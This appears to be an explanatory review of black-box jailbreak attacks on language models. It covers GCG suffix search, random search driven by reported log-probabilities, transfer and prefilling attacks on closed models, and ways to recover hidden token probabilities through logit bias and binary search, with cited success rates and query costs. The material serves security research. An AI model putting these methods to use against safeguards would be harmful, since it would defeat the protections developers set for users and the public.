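# Black-box attacks on language models that use logits, confidence scores or surrogate models, and their practical limits

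## What the attacker optimises and what it can observe

In a black-box attack on a language model, the attacker can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The goal is to get output that the model's developer meant to prevent. The attacker usually works by trial and error, keeping each change to the input that brings the result closer to that goal. This requires a way to measure progress. Some interfaces return probabilities along with the text, some return a single score, and many return text alone. An attacker who gets too little information from the target can also use a surrogate model, which the attacker can inspect, in its place.

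### From text to probabilities

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens of thousands of entries. A program called a tokenizer splits the input into tokens. For the next position in the text, the model then computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

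P(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, "rain", "snow" and "fog", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax takes their exponentials, 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, and divides each by their sum, 11.11, to give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The natural logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities or logprobs, are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The gaps between the logprobs equal the gaps between the logits, because softmax discards only a constant shared by all the tokens. Adding 5 to all three logits, for example, would not change the probabilities. A full list of logprobs is therefore as useful as the logits for most attacks.

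The model next picks a token, either the most likely one (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. If a reworded prompt raised the probability of "snow" from 0.245 to 0.40 but "rain" remained the most likely token, greedy decoding would still output "rain", and someone who reads only the text could not tell that the probabilities had changed.

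### The target string

A jailbreak is a user's prompt that gets a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction that a third party plants in material, such as a web page or an email, that the model processes for someone else. An adversarial image is a picture with small pixel changes that make a classifier mislabel it or that steer a model that accepts both images and text.

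Most of the attacks that use logits or scores are jailbreaks, and most of them share one objective. The attacker takes a prompt p, appends an adversarial suffix x (a string of tokens that a search program chooses), and names a target string y that the model should produce. The search tries to minimise the negative log-probability of the target:

L(x) = −Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | p, x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

Suppose the target is "Blue whales sing", which is three tokens long, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The loss is 3.91 + 0.69 + 0.11 = 4.71. If swapping one suffix token raises the first probability to 0.05, the loss falls to 3.79. This gives the attacker a reason to keep the swap, even though the model will almost certainly still open its reply with something else.

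The attacker chooses which string to target. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) used an affirmative opening that restates the user's request and left the rest of the answer open. They argued that a complete harmful answer would be a poor target because many different answers would serve, and the model may assign a higher probability to another. It would also tie the suffix to a single request. Targeting only the first word is too loose, because a suffix that tells the model to forget the request and tell a joke also makes "sure" a likely first word. The objective is therefore a proxy that relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun, which a low loss doesn't guarantee.

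For this reason papers also report an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal according to a stated judge. The judge can be a fixed rule, a person or another model, and the choice can greatly affect the rate. Zou and colleagues measured success in two ways on open models from 2023. When the goal was to make the model print an exact harmful string, their attack succeeded on 88% of strings with Vicuna-7B and 57% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. When the goal was a reasonable attempt at carrying out a harmful instruction, which sometimes took human judgment to decide, the rates were 99% and 56%. The rate also depends on the number of tries. For Google's PaLM 2, they sampled eight completions per test case and counted a success if any one complied.

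A simpler judge checks for refusals. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an attack counts as successful if the reply contains none of 29 listed phrases. Most are apologies or statements of inability, but the list also includes "illegal", "OpenAI" and "Hello!". This rule counts a full answer as a failure if it mentions that the act is illegal, and counts nonsense as a success if it contains none of the phrases. Success rates from different judges are not comparable without checking what each judge accepts.

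### Levels of access

What an attacker can do about L(x) depends on what comes back from the target.

| What the attacker has | What the attacker can compute |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | The exact loss for any target string, plus an estimate of the effect of every possible token swap |
| Full logits | The exact loss for any target string, but no gradient |
| Top-k log-probabilities | The exact loss while every target token is among the k most likely; otherwise a ceiling on the missing token's probability |
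| A single score | A ranking of inputs by that score, which may or may not follow the attacker's goal |
| Text only | Whether an attempt worked, and a rough frequency after many repeats |
| No queries | Nothing about the target; only the loss on a surrogate |

The gradient, in the first row, is the list of slopes that gives how much the loss would change for a small change in each part of the input. Computing it requires working backwards through the network, so the attacker needs the weights.

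An attacker with full logits can compute the loss only if the interface lets it place the earlier target tokens before the position being scored. The loss uses the probability of each target token given the previous ones, and the model would not have written the first target token on its own. If the interface allows this, one query per target token is enough.

A search against a well-trained refusal begins with the target token too unlikely to appear in a top-k list, so the attacker may not see early progress. Suppose an interface lists the five most likely tokens and the fifth has probability 0.001. A target token missing from the list has at most that probability, and it could have a millionth of it. A suffix change that makes the token a thousand times more likely may then have no visible effect on the list.

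An attacker who sees only text can still estimate a reply's probability by repeating the query, provided the model samples at random. If a reply occurs on average once in 1,000 attempts, there is a 37% chance that 1,000 queries will never produce it. Comparing two suffixes that produce the reply about this rarely would take many thousands of queries for each.

Researchers on image classifiers sorted attackers this way before language models became the target. Khan, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization*, separated attackers who see logits, all class probabilities, or only the top few probabilities or labels, and called the label-only setting much harder. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, explained that a label carries less information about what the model learned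 because it is only the index of the largest probability. One experiment in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) gave the attacker only the top label and its probability. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used "no-box" for an attacker who cannot query the target at all.

The table ranks attacks by how much information the attacker receives, which only loosely matches how much of a threat they pose. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) argues that attacks needing only the final decision matter more in practice, because deployed systems rarely expose scores and because these attacks are harder to block with defences that scramble gradients or scores. The number of queries also matters. An attacker who sees detailed output but is limited to 50 queries may achieve less than one who sees little but has no limit.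 *Luring of Transferable Adversarial Perturbations in the Black-Box Paradigm* (Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre, 2020) points out that heavy querying may look suspicious to the provider.

### Greedy coordinate gradient

The usual white-box baseline for black-box methods is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an algorithm from Zou and colleagues. It starts from a placeholder suffix, 20 tokens long in their main experiments, and improves it one token at a time. Ideally it would try every possible single-token swap and keep the best. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that would take 640,000 loss evaluations per improvement, so GCG first narrows down the candidate swaps.

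The attacker uses gradients to build the shortlist. It represents each token as a "one-hot" vector, with a one in that token's place and zeros everywhere else. The loss is a smooth function of this vector, so the attacker can differentiate it to get a linear estimate, for every vocabulary entry, of how the loss would change if that entry replaced the current token. GCG does this at all 20 positions and keeps the 256 most promising tokens at each, which leaves 5,120 swaps.

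It draws 512 of these at random and applies each swap to a separate copy of the suffix. It runs every copy through the model, computes L exactly and adopts the copy with the lowest loss. In the algorithm as Zou and colleagues published it, this happens even if the current suffix has a lower loss than all 512 copies, so the loss can rise. Then it computes new gradients and repeats. Over 500 steps, it performs 500 × 512 = 256,000 loss evaluations, which account for most of the computation.

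Choosing among the 512 copies takes no gradients. The attacker only compares their losses, which can come from its own graphics card or a remote interface. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) builds a black-box attack on this observation. The attacker can shortlist swaps using a surrogate's loss or propose them at random, as long as the target supplies the losses used to choose between them.

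Attackers seem to lose less without gradients than one might expect. Hayase and colleagues improved GCG's search by testing one swap at each position, finding the position where the loss fell most, and concentrating further swaps there. With gradients, the improved version needed about half as many loss queries on Vicuna-7B as the original GCG. With random swaps in place of gradients, it still outperformed the original by about 30%. This suggests that much of GCG's strength comes from trying many candidates and measuring each one exactly, although the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of gradients because the original lacked the improved search.

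AutoPrompt, the method that GCG extends, uses the same gradients but selects one position before searching for replacements. With the same number of candidates per step, AutoPrompt produced 25% of the exact strings on Vicuna-7B, compared with 88% for GCG. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AutoPrompt produced 3% and GCG 57%.

GCG can also sum the losses over several requests and several models and search for one suffix that works for all of them. Zou and colleagues used this method to make suffixes on open models that also worked on some closed ones, though the results were very uneven.

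### Origins in attacks on image classifiers

The black-box methods now used on language models come from earlier work on image classifiers, where an attacker wants a picture that looks unchanged to a person but gets the wrong label.

One approach is to estimate the gradient from outputs. ZOO, the attack of Chen and colleagues, nudges a pixel up by a small amount h, then down by the same amount, and divides the difference in loss by 2h:

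gᵢ ≈ [L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here x is the image and eᵢ picks out pixel i. This estimate takes two queries per pixel value. For Inception-v3, an image classifier with 268,203 input values, one full gradient takes 536,406 evaluations, and an attack may need hundreds of gradient steps. ZOO therefore updates a few pixels at a time, starting with those likely to matter. It also depends on clean scores. Khan and colleagues found that adding random noise to a classifier's outputs cut ZOO's success rate significantly, even when the attacker averaged over repeated queries.

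Random search does not use the gradient. In *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) picked a random direction in image space, added a small step along it, and kept the step if the probability of the correct label fell; otherwise they tried the opposite step. This took about 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update. The median attack on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, needed 944 queries to cause any mislabelling and 7,038 to force a label of the attacker's choice. They reported that earlier attacks typically needed tens or hundreds of thousands. In *GenAttack*, Alzantot, Zhang and colleagues (2018) evolved a population of altered images, using the target's scores to select the parents of each generation, and reported 237 times fewer queries than ZOO on Inception-v3.

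If the target returns only a label, the attacker can't see small improvements and needs a different search method. Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts with an image that the classifier already mislabels, however different it looks from the original. It then moves the image towards the original step by step, keeping only the steps that preserve the wrong label. The final changes were about as small as those of gradient-based attacks. The method doesn't apply easily to jailbreaks, because it starts with a success and then makes the change less visible. Finding the first success is the hard part of a jailbreak, and most attackers have no need to shrink the suffix afterwards.

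Papernot and colleagues used a surrogate model. They sent a remote classifier a small set of inputs, trained a local model on the labels it returned, used the local model to choose new inputs that would reveal most about the target's decision boundaries, and repeated the process. They then used ordinary gradient methods to create adversarial images against the local model and sent those images to the target. A classifier hosted by MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of them. Attackers of language models can often download an open model instead of training a surrogate. The downloaded model may already have been trained on the target's outputs. Zou and colleagues noted that Vicuna's training data included ChatGPT's outputs and suggested that this was one reason their suffixes transferred better to GPT models.

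### Why text is harder to search

All the image attacks that use scores rely on small steps. Making a pixel slightly brighter usually changes the score slightly too. Guo and colleagues found that either adding or subtracting a step lowered the correct label's probability for 73% of random single-pixel directions and 98% of random low-frequency patterns. A token has no slightly different version and no opposite. An attacker can replace "rain" with "snow" or "brick", but learns the effect of each swap only by trying it. This is also why GCG uses its gradients only to shortlist swaps, because a gradient describes the effect of an infinitesimal change and a token swap is always larger than that.

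Some researchers tried to smooth the problem by searching over continuous mixtures of tokens and then converting the result to text. Zou and colleagues tested one such method, GBDA, and another gradient-based method, PEZ, on the exact-string task, and neither produced a match on either model.

Tokenization adds a difficulty that attacks on images don't face. A search may select the tokens "abc" and "def", but when the attacker sends the text "abcdef", the target's tokenizer may split it into "abcd" and "ef", so the model receives an input that the search never tested. Hayase and colleagues converted each candidate to text and retokenized it before scoring it, and saw no loss in success rate.

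Text gives the attacker one freedom that images don't. An altered image has to look like the original, while a suffix can be gibberish, although filters can easily spot gibberish. This freedom doesn't seem to make up for how irregular the search space is. Hayase and colleagues observed that the starting point barely affects whether an attack succeeds in vision, but it mattered much more when they tried to make GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a 2023 model, print exact strings. Starting from random tokens worked for 2 of the first 20 strings. Starting from a prompt that repeated the target string solved 161 of 574 before the search had made a single swap.

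## Searching with reported token probabilities

Random search is the simplest way to exploit a reported log-probability (logprob). The attacker appends a string of arbitrary tokens to the request and reads the logprob of the target token, then changes part of the string at random and reads it again. If the logprob has risen, the attacker keeps the new string, and otherwise goes back to the old one. The search continues until the model produces the target or the query budget runs out. If it stalls, the attacker can restart from a different string.

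### A worked example

In this invented example, a restaurant owner has told the restaurant's chatbot not to name tonight's dessert. Whenever a customer asks, its reply begins with "Sorry". An attacker wants the reply to begin with "Plums" instead, so they add four filler words to the question and replace them one at a time. The chatbot uses greedy decoding, so it always outputs its most likely token.

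| Word replaced | Logprob of "Plums" | Probability | Decision | Reply begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −9.2 | 0.0001 | Starting point | Sorry |
| Third | −9.7 | 0.00006 | Undo | Sorry |
| First | −7.6 | 0.0005 | Keep | Sorry |
| Fourth | −8.1 | 0.0003 | Undo | Sorry |
| Second | −5.3 | 0.005 | Keep | Sorry |
| Third | −2.3 | 0.10 | Keep | Sorry |
| First | −0.6 | 0.55 | Keep | Plums |

The probability of "Plums" rose a thousandfold over the six queries. Someone who saw only the replies would have read "Sorry" each time and had no reason to prefer one version of the question to another.

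The score saves many queries because the attacker can find and keep improvements one at a time. The run above needed four useful replacements. If each has a 1 in 500 chance of being found on a random try, an attacker who can recognise and keep them needs about 2,000 queries on average. An attacker with no score would have to find all four at once, which has a chance of 1 in 500⁴, or 1 in 62.5 billion, on each try. In real suffixes, the effect of one token depends on the others, so a search can reach a string that no single replacement improves. Restarts help in that case.

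### The search and the hand-written prompt

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) used this kind of search in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*. They put each harmful request into a hand-written prompt template, added a suffix, and searched for changes to the suffix that raised the logprob of a target token such as "Sure". They allowed up to ten restarts of up to 10,000 iterations each, or at most 100,000 scored inputs per request. GPT-4 judged the replies on a scale of 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success.

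"Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks" reported a 100% success rate on twelve models from 2023 and 2024: Vicuna-13B, Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Mini, Nemotron-4-340B, three sizes of Llama-2-Chat, Llama-3-Instruct-8B, Gemma-7B, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and R2D2. R2D2's developers had trained it specifically to resist the GCG attack. Most of the models have public weights, but the search used only their output probabilities.

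The 100% success rate is for the whole attack, which combines random search with other techniques. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template succeeded on every request without the search. On Llama-2-Chat-7B, the template alone never succeeded, and adding random search raised the success rate to about half (the paper gives 48% in its text and 50% in a table). Andriushchenko and colleagues got the rest through what they call self-transfer, which starts the search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request. R2D2 needed a different kind of template because it was especially sensitive to prompts that contain worked examples.

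The headline figure mostly measures what skilled people can do when they adapt an attack to each model, and it is poor evidence for what random search can do without a prepared starting point. Andriushchenko and colleagues likewise name adaptivity as the common theme of their attacks.

The template probably also made a one-word target workable by keeping the model on the request. Zou and colleagues had rejected such targets because replies could change the subject, and Andriushchenko and colleagues still saw replies that opened with "Sure" and went off topic. The advantage of a one-word target is that the attacker needs only one score per candidate, rather than a score for every token in a full sentence.

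At the time, Anthropic's Claude models did not return log-probabilities, so the team could not run the search on them directly. It used two methods instead, and reported 100% success with one or the other on every Claude model it tested. One was a transfer attack, which replays a prompt developed on another model. The other was prefilling, an interface option that lets the caller write the beginning of the model's reply, and so supply the agreeable opening without a search to elicit it.

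### What gradients add

In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) tested random search without a hand-written template. Their main attack, PAL, also uses a surrogate model. They removed the surrogate to get a simpler attack, the Random-Search Attack on LLMs (RAL), which proposes token replacements uniformly at random and ranks them by the target model's own scores. They also tested GCG++, their improved version of GCG, with and without gradients. All rates below are for Llama-2-7B, and an attack succeeds only if the model outputs the target string word for word.

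| Attack | Uses gradients | Budget per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original GCG | Yes | About 512,000 loss evaluations | 56% |
| GCG with a better target string | Yes | About 512,000 loss evaluations | 76% |
| GCG++ | Yes | About 512,000 loss evaluations | 94% (88% in another table) |
| GCG++ with random replacements | No | About 512,000 loss evaluations | 78% |
| RAL | No | 25,000 queries | 10% |

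The comparison between the two versions of GCG++ comes closest to isolating the gradient's effect. Without the gradient, the attack success rate fell by 16 percentage points, or by 10 if the lower figure for GCG++ is correct. Sitawarin and colleagues concluded that gradients are "only moderately useful" for attacks of this kind.

They also stressed that GCG++ without gradients beat the original GCG by 22 points. That gap is weaker evidence about gradients than it seems, because changing the target string alone raised the original GCG's success rate from 56% to 76%. Llama-2-7B has a strong tendency to start its reply with a space token. The original target began with "Sure", so the search had to overcome this tendency as well as the refusal. Putting a space before "Sure" left only the refusal to overcome. The change doesn't carry over to other models. With the standard loss, adding the space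 cut the success rate of GCG++ on Vicuna-7B from 90% to 22%.

GCG++ can also use a different loss, which its authors took from earlier attacks on image classifiers. For a target token y it is the amount by which the best competing token's logit exceeds the target's:

L(y) = max(0, maxⱼ≠ᵧ zⱼ − zᵧ)

In the dessert example, this would be the gap between "Sorry" and "Plums". It falls to zero once "Plums" becomes the most likely token, which is all that greedy decoding requires, while the standard loss keeps falling as the probability of "Plums" rises further. An attacker who sees log-probabilities can compute this gap exactly. The new loss raised GCG++ from 90% to 96% on Vicuna-7B but did not help on Llama-2-7B.

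The gradient-free search of Hayase and colleagues also outperformed the original GCG, which suggests the same conclusion, though it too benefited from a better search procedure. Both experiments used small open models from 2023, so they provide little evidence about how much gradients would matter against a much harder target.

Prior knowledge can also narrow the search. Andriushchenko and colleagues won a competition to find trojans by running random search over a restricted set of tokens. Trojans are secret strings that someone has trained a model to respond to.

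### How far 25,000 queries go

RAL's 10% is far below the 78% for GCG++ without gradients, although both pick replacements at random. Much of the difference comes from their budgets. GCG++ could score around 512,000 complete candidates, while RAL had 25,000 queries, most of which scored only one token.

Sitawarin and colleagues assumed an interface that lists the five most likely tokens. When the target token is missing from the list, RAL makes a second query and reconstructs the probability using another interface option. Target strings in their test set averaged about 18 tokens, so scoring one candidate in full could take 36 queries. A batch of 32 candidates could take 1,152, and the query budget would then allow only 21 steps.

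RAL uses fewer queries because it drops weak candidates early. It scores the first target token for every candidate in the batch. If some candidates already make that token the model's top choice, it drops the others and scores the second token for the rest. It stops when no candidate makes the next target token the top choice, then ranks the remaining candidates by their scores up to that point. This can discard a suffix that would have scored best over the full target string, but in the reported tests the saving in queries more than made up for it.

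RAL's success rate was 26% when two of the paper's authors read the replies and counted only those that could help someone carry out the request. The paper estimates the cost at $0.60 per success. Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which has one language model rewrite prompts for another, had reached 4% on the same model under a slightly different criterion. The 26% figure is usually quoted for RAL, but it isn't comparable to the 78% and 94% in the table above, which count exact matches.

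### Noise in the scores

A search that compares scores needs them to be repeatable, but hosted models are not fully deterministic. When Hayase and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct the same prompt and target 1,000 times, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.068. The best and worst candidates held by their search at any time usually differed in loss by at least 3, so they measured each candidate only once. Noise matters more when a search is making little progress and its candidates have nearly equal losses.

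It also affects the success rate. When Hayase and colleagues retried each successful prompt once, 519 of them, about 90%, produced the target string again. A success rate based on single hits is therefore somewhat higher than what an attacker could rely on.

Sitawarin and colleagues found that replies were more stable when the most likely token had a larger lead over the second most likely. On the GPT models, they therefore continued the search until the target token's logit was 1 higher than that of any other token, which makes it about 2.7 times as likely as the next token. On the other models, a lead of 0.001 was enough.

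This accidental noise is much too small to serve as a defence, unlike the deliberate noise that Khan and colleagues added to image classifiers. To hide an improvement of 3 in the loss, a provider would have to distort its log-probabilities so much that they would be much less useful to legitimate users.

### When the score and the goal diverge

All of these searches rely on the model continuing its response as it began, a tendency that *LLM-Agnostic Semantic Representation Attack* (2026) attributes to each token's dependence on the tokens before it. The model often does so, but it can also open by agreeing and then refuse, or comply without opening that way.

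An attack can succeed even if the model doesn't write the target string that the attack optimizes for. Sitawarin and colleagues judged 37 of 50 PAL attacks on GPT-3.5-Turbo-1106 successful, but only 6 of the 37 replies repeated the target string. Some of the others differed trivially, with "here's" instead of "here is". Others skipped the agreeable opening and began directly with the content, such as the title of an article or the greeting of a letter.

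A model can also produce the target string without the harmful content. Sitawarin and colleagues describe replies in which a model claimed to explain how to make an explosive but gave a food recipe. The same version of PAL got the exact string from Llama-2-7B in 38% of cases and from GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 in 28%, but people judged the replies harmful in 48% of cases for Llama-2-7B and 78% for the GPT model. Ranking the two models by exact matches would therefore have wrongly made the GPT model look more robust.

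*AdvPrefix* (2024) reports a more direct test, in which the researchers supplied the agreeable opening themselves. This is the best result a search for that opening could achieve, but the failure rate remained high because an opening's probability is the sum of the probabilities of all replies that begin with it, including the evasive and useless ones.

Suppose one suffix makes the dessert chatbot begin its reply with "Sure" 90% of the time, but only 20% of those replies go on to name the dessert. Another suffix produces "Sure" 50% of the time, and 80% of those replies name the dessert. A search that scores suffixes only by the probability of "Sure" would choose the first, even though it reveals the dessert in 18% of replies and the second does so in 40%.

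Changing the score to penalise refusals doesn't solve the problem. *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (2024) describes a search that minimised the probability of a list of standard refusals. It found prompts that made Llama-2 models refuse in mock-Shakespearean English, using phrases that were not on the list. The score improved, and an automatic judge that looks for stock refusal phrases could have counted these replies as successes.

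### Objectives that look past the opening

Sitawarin and colleagues write down what the attacker would ideally maximise. For an input x, it is the probability of success summed over every possible reply y:

P(success | x) = Σᵧ P(success | y) · P(y | x)

Computing this sum exactly is infeasible because the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length. GCG and related methods replace it with a single opening to a reply, and researchers have looked for better approximations.

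One option is to keep the fixed opening but choose a better one. Sitawarin and colleagues suggested using openings that the target had written in successful attacks. *AdvPrefix* selects openings separately for each model, favouring those that the model is likely to produce and then follow with a real answer. This works with the same reported probabilities, so it would be the easiest change for a black-box attacker to adopt.

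*REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the fixed target text with an objective based on a judge's scores. The attack samples replies from the model, has the judge score them, and uses the scores to raise the probability of a harmful reply in any wording. The paper argues that the usual objective is inconsistent because an attack could reach the best possible score and still fail. Under the new objective, a perfect score would mean a successful attack, provided the judge is right.

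*NonTextual Target Attack* (2025) also uses a scoring model that estimates the probability that a reply is unsafe. The attack alternates between searching for a reply that scores as unsafe and is relevant to the original request, and searching for a prompt that would make the target model give that reply. The relevance condition guards against prompts that produce an unsafe reply about a different subject.

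*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) tests an objective based on entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over tokens. In the paper's examples, attacks with the usual objective produced replies that began "Sure, here's". With the entropy objective, successful attacks produced replies that began directly with a story or script, much like the models' answers to similar harmless requests. This fits what Sitawarin and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5's replies, and suggests that the agreeable opening comes partly from the attack.

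Judging whole replies is expensive for an attacker who pays per query, which is largely why attacks still target a fixed opening. RAL and PAL requested one output token per scoring query, and a 150-token reply only for the best candidate at the end of each step, to check whether the attack had worked. Judging every candidate by its full reply would have taken about 150 times as much output, and with random sampling they might have needed several replies for each.

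### An attack that needs only five log-probabilities

Reported probabilities can also help an attacker who is not searching for a suffix. Wang, Hu and Wagner (2025), in *JULI*, reported an average harmfulness score of 4.19 out of 5 on Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro. The attack required the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each position, and an interface that would continue a partial reply supplied by the caller. LINT, an earlier attack that also worked on the output, required the 500 most likely tokens, but Wang and colleagues note that commercial interfaces usually return at most 20.

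The 4.19 is an average rating by a GPT model, so it can't be compared with the success rates above. Wang and colleagues warn that this common kind of rating tends to be inflated, because it gives high scores to replies that merely agree to help, and even to some gibberish. Two of the researchers rated 120 replies by hand and found that a stricter automatic score, which prioritizes how informative a reply is, came closer to their ratings.

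## Recovering probabilities the interface hides

An interface that lists the five most likely tokens rarely lists the one an attacker wants. Sitawarin and colleagues noted that "Sure", the usual opening of a target string, is normally missing from the list. Until March 2024, attackers could get around this on OpenAI's interface with logit bias, an option that adds a constant chosen by the caller to a token's logit. They could raise the target token's logit until the token appeared in the list, read its inflated probability, and calculate its probability without the bias.

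### Undoing a known bias

Suppose the target token has probability p and the attacker adds b to its logit. In the softmax formula, the token's exponential grows by a factor of eᵇ and every other token's stays the same. Measured against the old total, the target now has a share of eᵇp and the other tokens together still have 1 − p. The new probability, p_b, is therefore:

p_b = eᵇp / (eᵇp + 1 − p)

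Solving for p gives the correction that Hayase and colleagues used:

p = p_b / (eᵇ(1 − p_b) + p_b)

Suppose the restaurant's chatbot begins its reply with "Quince" with probability 0.000001, and the attacker adds a bias of 13. Since e¹³ is about 442,413, eᵇp is 0.442 and p_b is 0.442 / 1.442, or about 0.307. At most two other tokens can have a higher probability than that, so "Quince" must appear in a list of the five most probable tokens. Putting 0.307 and 13 into the correction returns 0.000001.

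Without the bias or any reported scores, the attacker would have to sample replies and count how many begin with "Quince". For n samples and a true probability p, the relative standard error is about 1/√(np), so an error of 10% requires about 100 such replies. If one reply in a million begins with "Quince", that takes about 100 million samples, whereas a single biased query gives a more accurate estimate.

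The attacker needs a bias large enough to put the token on the list, but small enough that the reported digits still show how far p_b is from 1. A bias of 30, for example, would give "Quince" a probability of about 0.9999999. An interface that rounded logprobs to six decimal places would report its logprob as zero, and the correction would return a probability of 1 instead of one in a million.

Hayase and colleagues avoided both problems by estimating each new candidate's probability from earlier steps of the search. Each new candidate differed from an earlier one by a single token, so the earlier candidate's probability was a good guess. They set the bias to minus the logarithm of that guess, which brings p_b to about one half if the guess is right. This worked more than 99% of the time.

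Sitawarin and colleagues used a large fixed bias and a reference token. Softmax preserves the gap between any two logprobs, except that the bias adds exactly b to it. They sent one query without the bias and one with it, and compared the target token y with the token that had ranked first in the unbiased query:

log p(y) = log p′(y) − log p′(top) + log p(top) − b

The primes mark values from the biased query. If "Sorry" has a probability of 0.9, its unbiased logprob is −0.11. With a bias of 30 on "Quince", the logprob of "Quince" rounds to 0 and that of "Sorry" falls to −16.29. The formula gives "Quince" an unbiased logprob of 0 + 16.29 − 0.11 − 30 = −13.82, or a probability of one in a million. Rounding does no harm here because the information is in the logprob of "Sorry", which is no longer close to zero.

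### When only the chosen token is visible

Some interfaces accept a logit bias but return no probabilities. If the model uses greedy decoding, the attacker can search for the smallest bias on a target token that makes the model output that token. This bias equals the gap between the token's original logit and the highest logit.

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, used binary search to find this gap. The attacker doubles the bias until the target token appears, then repeatedly tests the middle of the remaining range. For "Quince", the gap is 13.71. Biases of 1, 2, 4 and 8 would still produce "Sorry", and 16 would produce "Quince". Testing 12, 14, 13, 13.5 and 13.75 would then narrow the gap to between 13.5 and 13.75. An eleventh query would give the ratio of the two probabilities to within about 6%.

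Each query halves the remaining uncertainty, so ten more queries would make the estimate about a thousand times more precise. Sampling, by contrast, needs four times as many samples to halve its error.

The search gives the gap between the target's logprob and the top token's. If the interface also reports the top token's logprob, the attacker can subtract the gap from it to get the target's logprob. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) describes this combination for OpenAI's interface. If the interface reports no logprobs, the attacker needs the gap for every token in the vocabulary to work out absolute probabilities. With 32,000 tokens and ten queries each, that is 320,000 queries for a single position in the text.

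An attacker searching for a suffix can skip that step, because GCG++ uses the gap itself as its loss. An interface that returns only text can therefore still provide a continuous score if it accepts a logit bias.

Morris and colleagues tested binary search on a simulated interface built on Llama-2 and recovered useful probabilities in fewer queries than random sampling needed. They wanted to reconstruct hidden prompts, the instructions a company places before the user's text. Given the full list of next-token probabilities from Llama-2-7B, their inversion model recovered 27% of test prompts exactly. The model did poorly unless it had almost the entire list, including tokens so unlikely that random sampling would almost never produce them.

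### Precision and price

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues compared several ways to recover a model's full list of logits. They measured precision in bits, where each extra bit halves the error.

| Scores returned | Method | Bits of precision | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top five | Raise four tokens at a time and compare them with a reference token | 23.0 | 0.25 |
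| Top five | Raise five tokens at a time, with no reference token | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Top one | Lower one token's logit by 1 and watch the top token | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| None | Binary search on one token at a time | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| None | The best method that tests many tokens at once | 18.0 | 3.7 |

Raising five tokens without a reference should have needed the fewest queries, at 0.2 per logit. In practice it needed repeat queries because its formula subtracts a number very close to 1 from 1, which loses digits just as the correction with a bias of 30 does.

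The method that watches the top token works even if −1 is the only bias the interface allows. Lowering the target's logit moves some of its probability to the other tokens, and the target's original probability can be calculated from how much the top token's probability rises. The method would be of little use for an unlikely target such as "Quince", because the top token's logprob would change by only about 0.0000006, which the ordinary variation between requests would hide.

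Withholding all scores raised the number of queries needed per logit from 0.25 to 3.7, or about 15 times. The comparison is different for a suffix search, because the attacker usually needs one token's score at each position and can't use one query for several tokens. Getting that score takes one or two queries with a top-five list and about ten with binary search. This is why Hayase and colleagues expected binary search to keep their attack possible on OpenAI's interface after the 2024 change, but with many more queries.

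### The cost of a whole target string

OpenAI's interface applied the same bias to every token of a reply, and a bias that suited one position could be wrong for the next. Hayase and colleagues therefore scored one target token per request, appending the earlier target tokens to the prompt. For a prompt of m tokens and a target of t tokens, the requests total mt + t(t + 1)/2 tokens. A 20-token prompt and an 18-token target would use 531 tokens. If the interface could return logprobs for text the caller supplies, an option often called echo, one request of 38 tokens would be enough. Doubling the target to 36 tokens would raise the total without echo to 1,386.

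The number of requests grows in the same way. If RAL had scored every candidate in full, it could have run only 21 steps at two queries per target token, or four using binary search at ten queries per token.

Like RAL, the attack of Hayase and colleagues stopped scoring weak candidates early, but by a different rule. It kept a list of the 128 best candidates found so far. A candidate's loss is a sum of terms that are never negative, so its running total never falls. Once that total exceeded the loss of the worst candidate on the list, the new candidate could no longer make the list, and the attack stopped scoring it. This reduced the total cost by about 30%. Unlike RAL's rule, this one never drops a candidate that full scoring would have kept.

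### Why identical requests give different scores

Hayase and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.068 in the total loss of an eight-token target. The loss varied even with the random seed fixed and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks tokens, set to zero. They estimated that their own calculations were accurate to at least three decimal places, so most of the variation had to come from OpenAI's side, though they did not know its cause.

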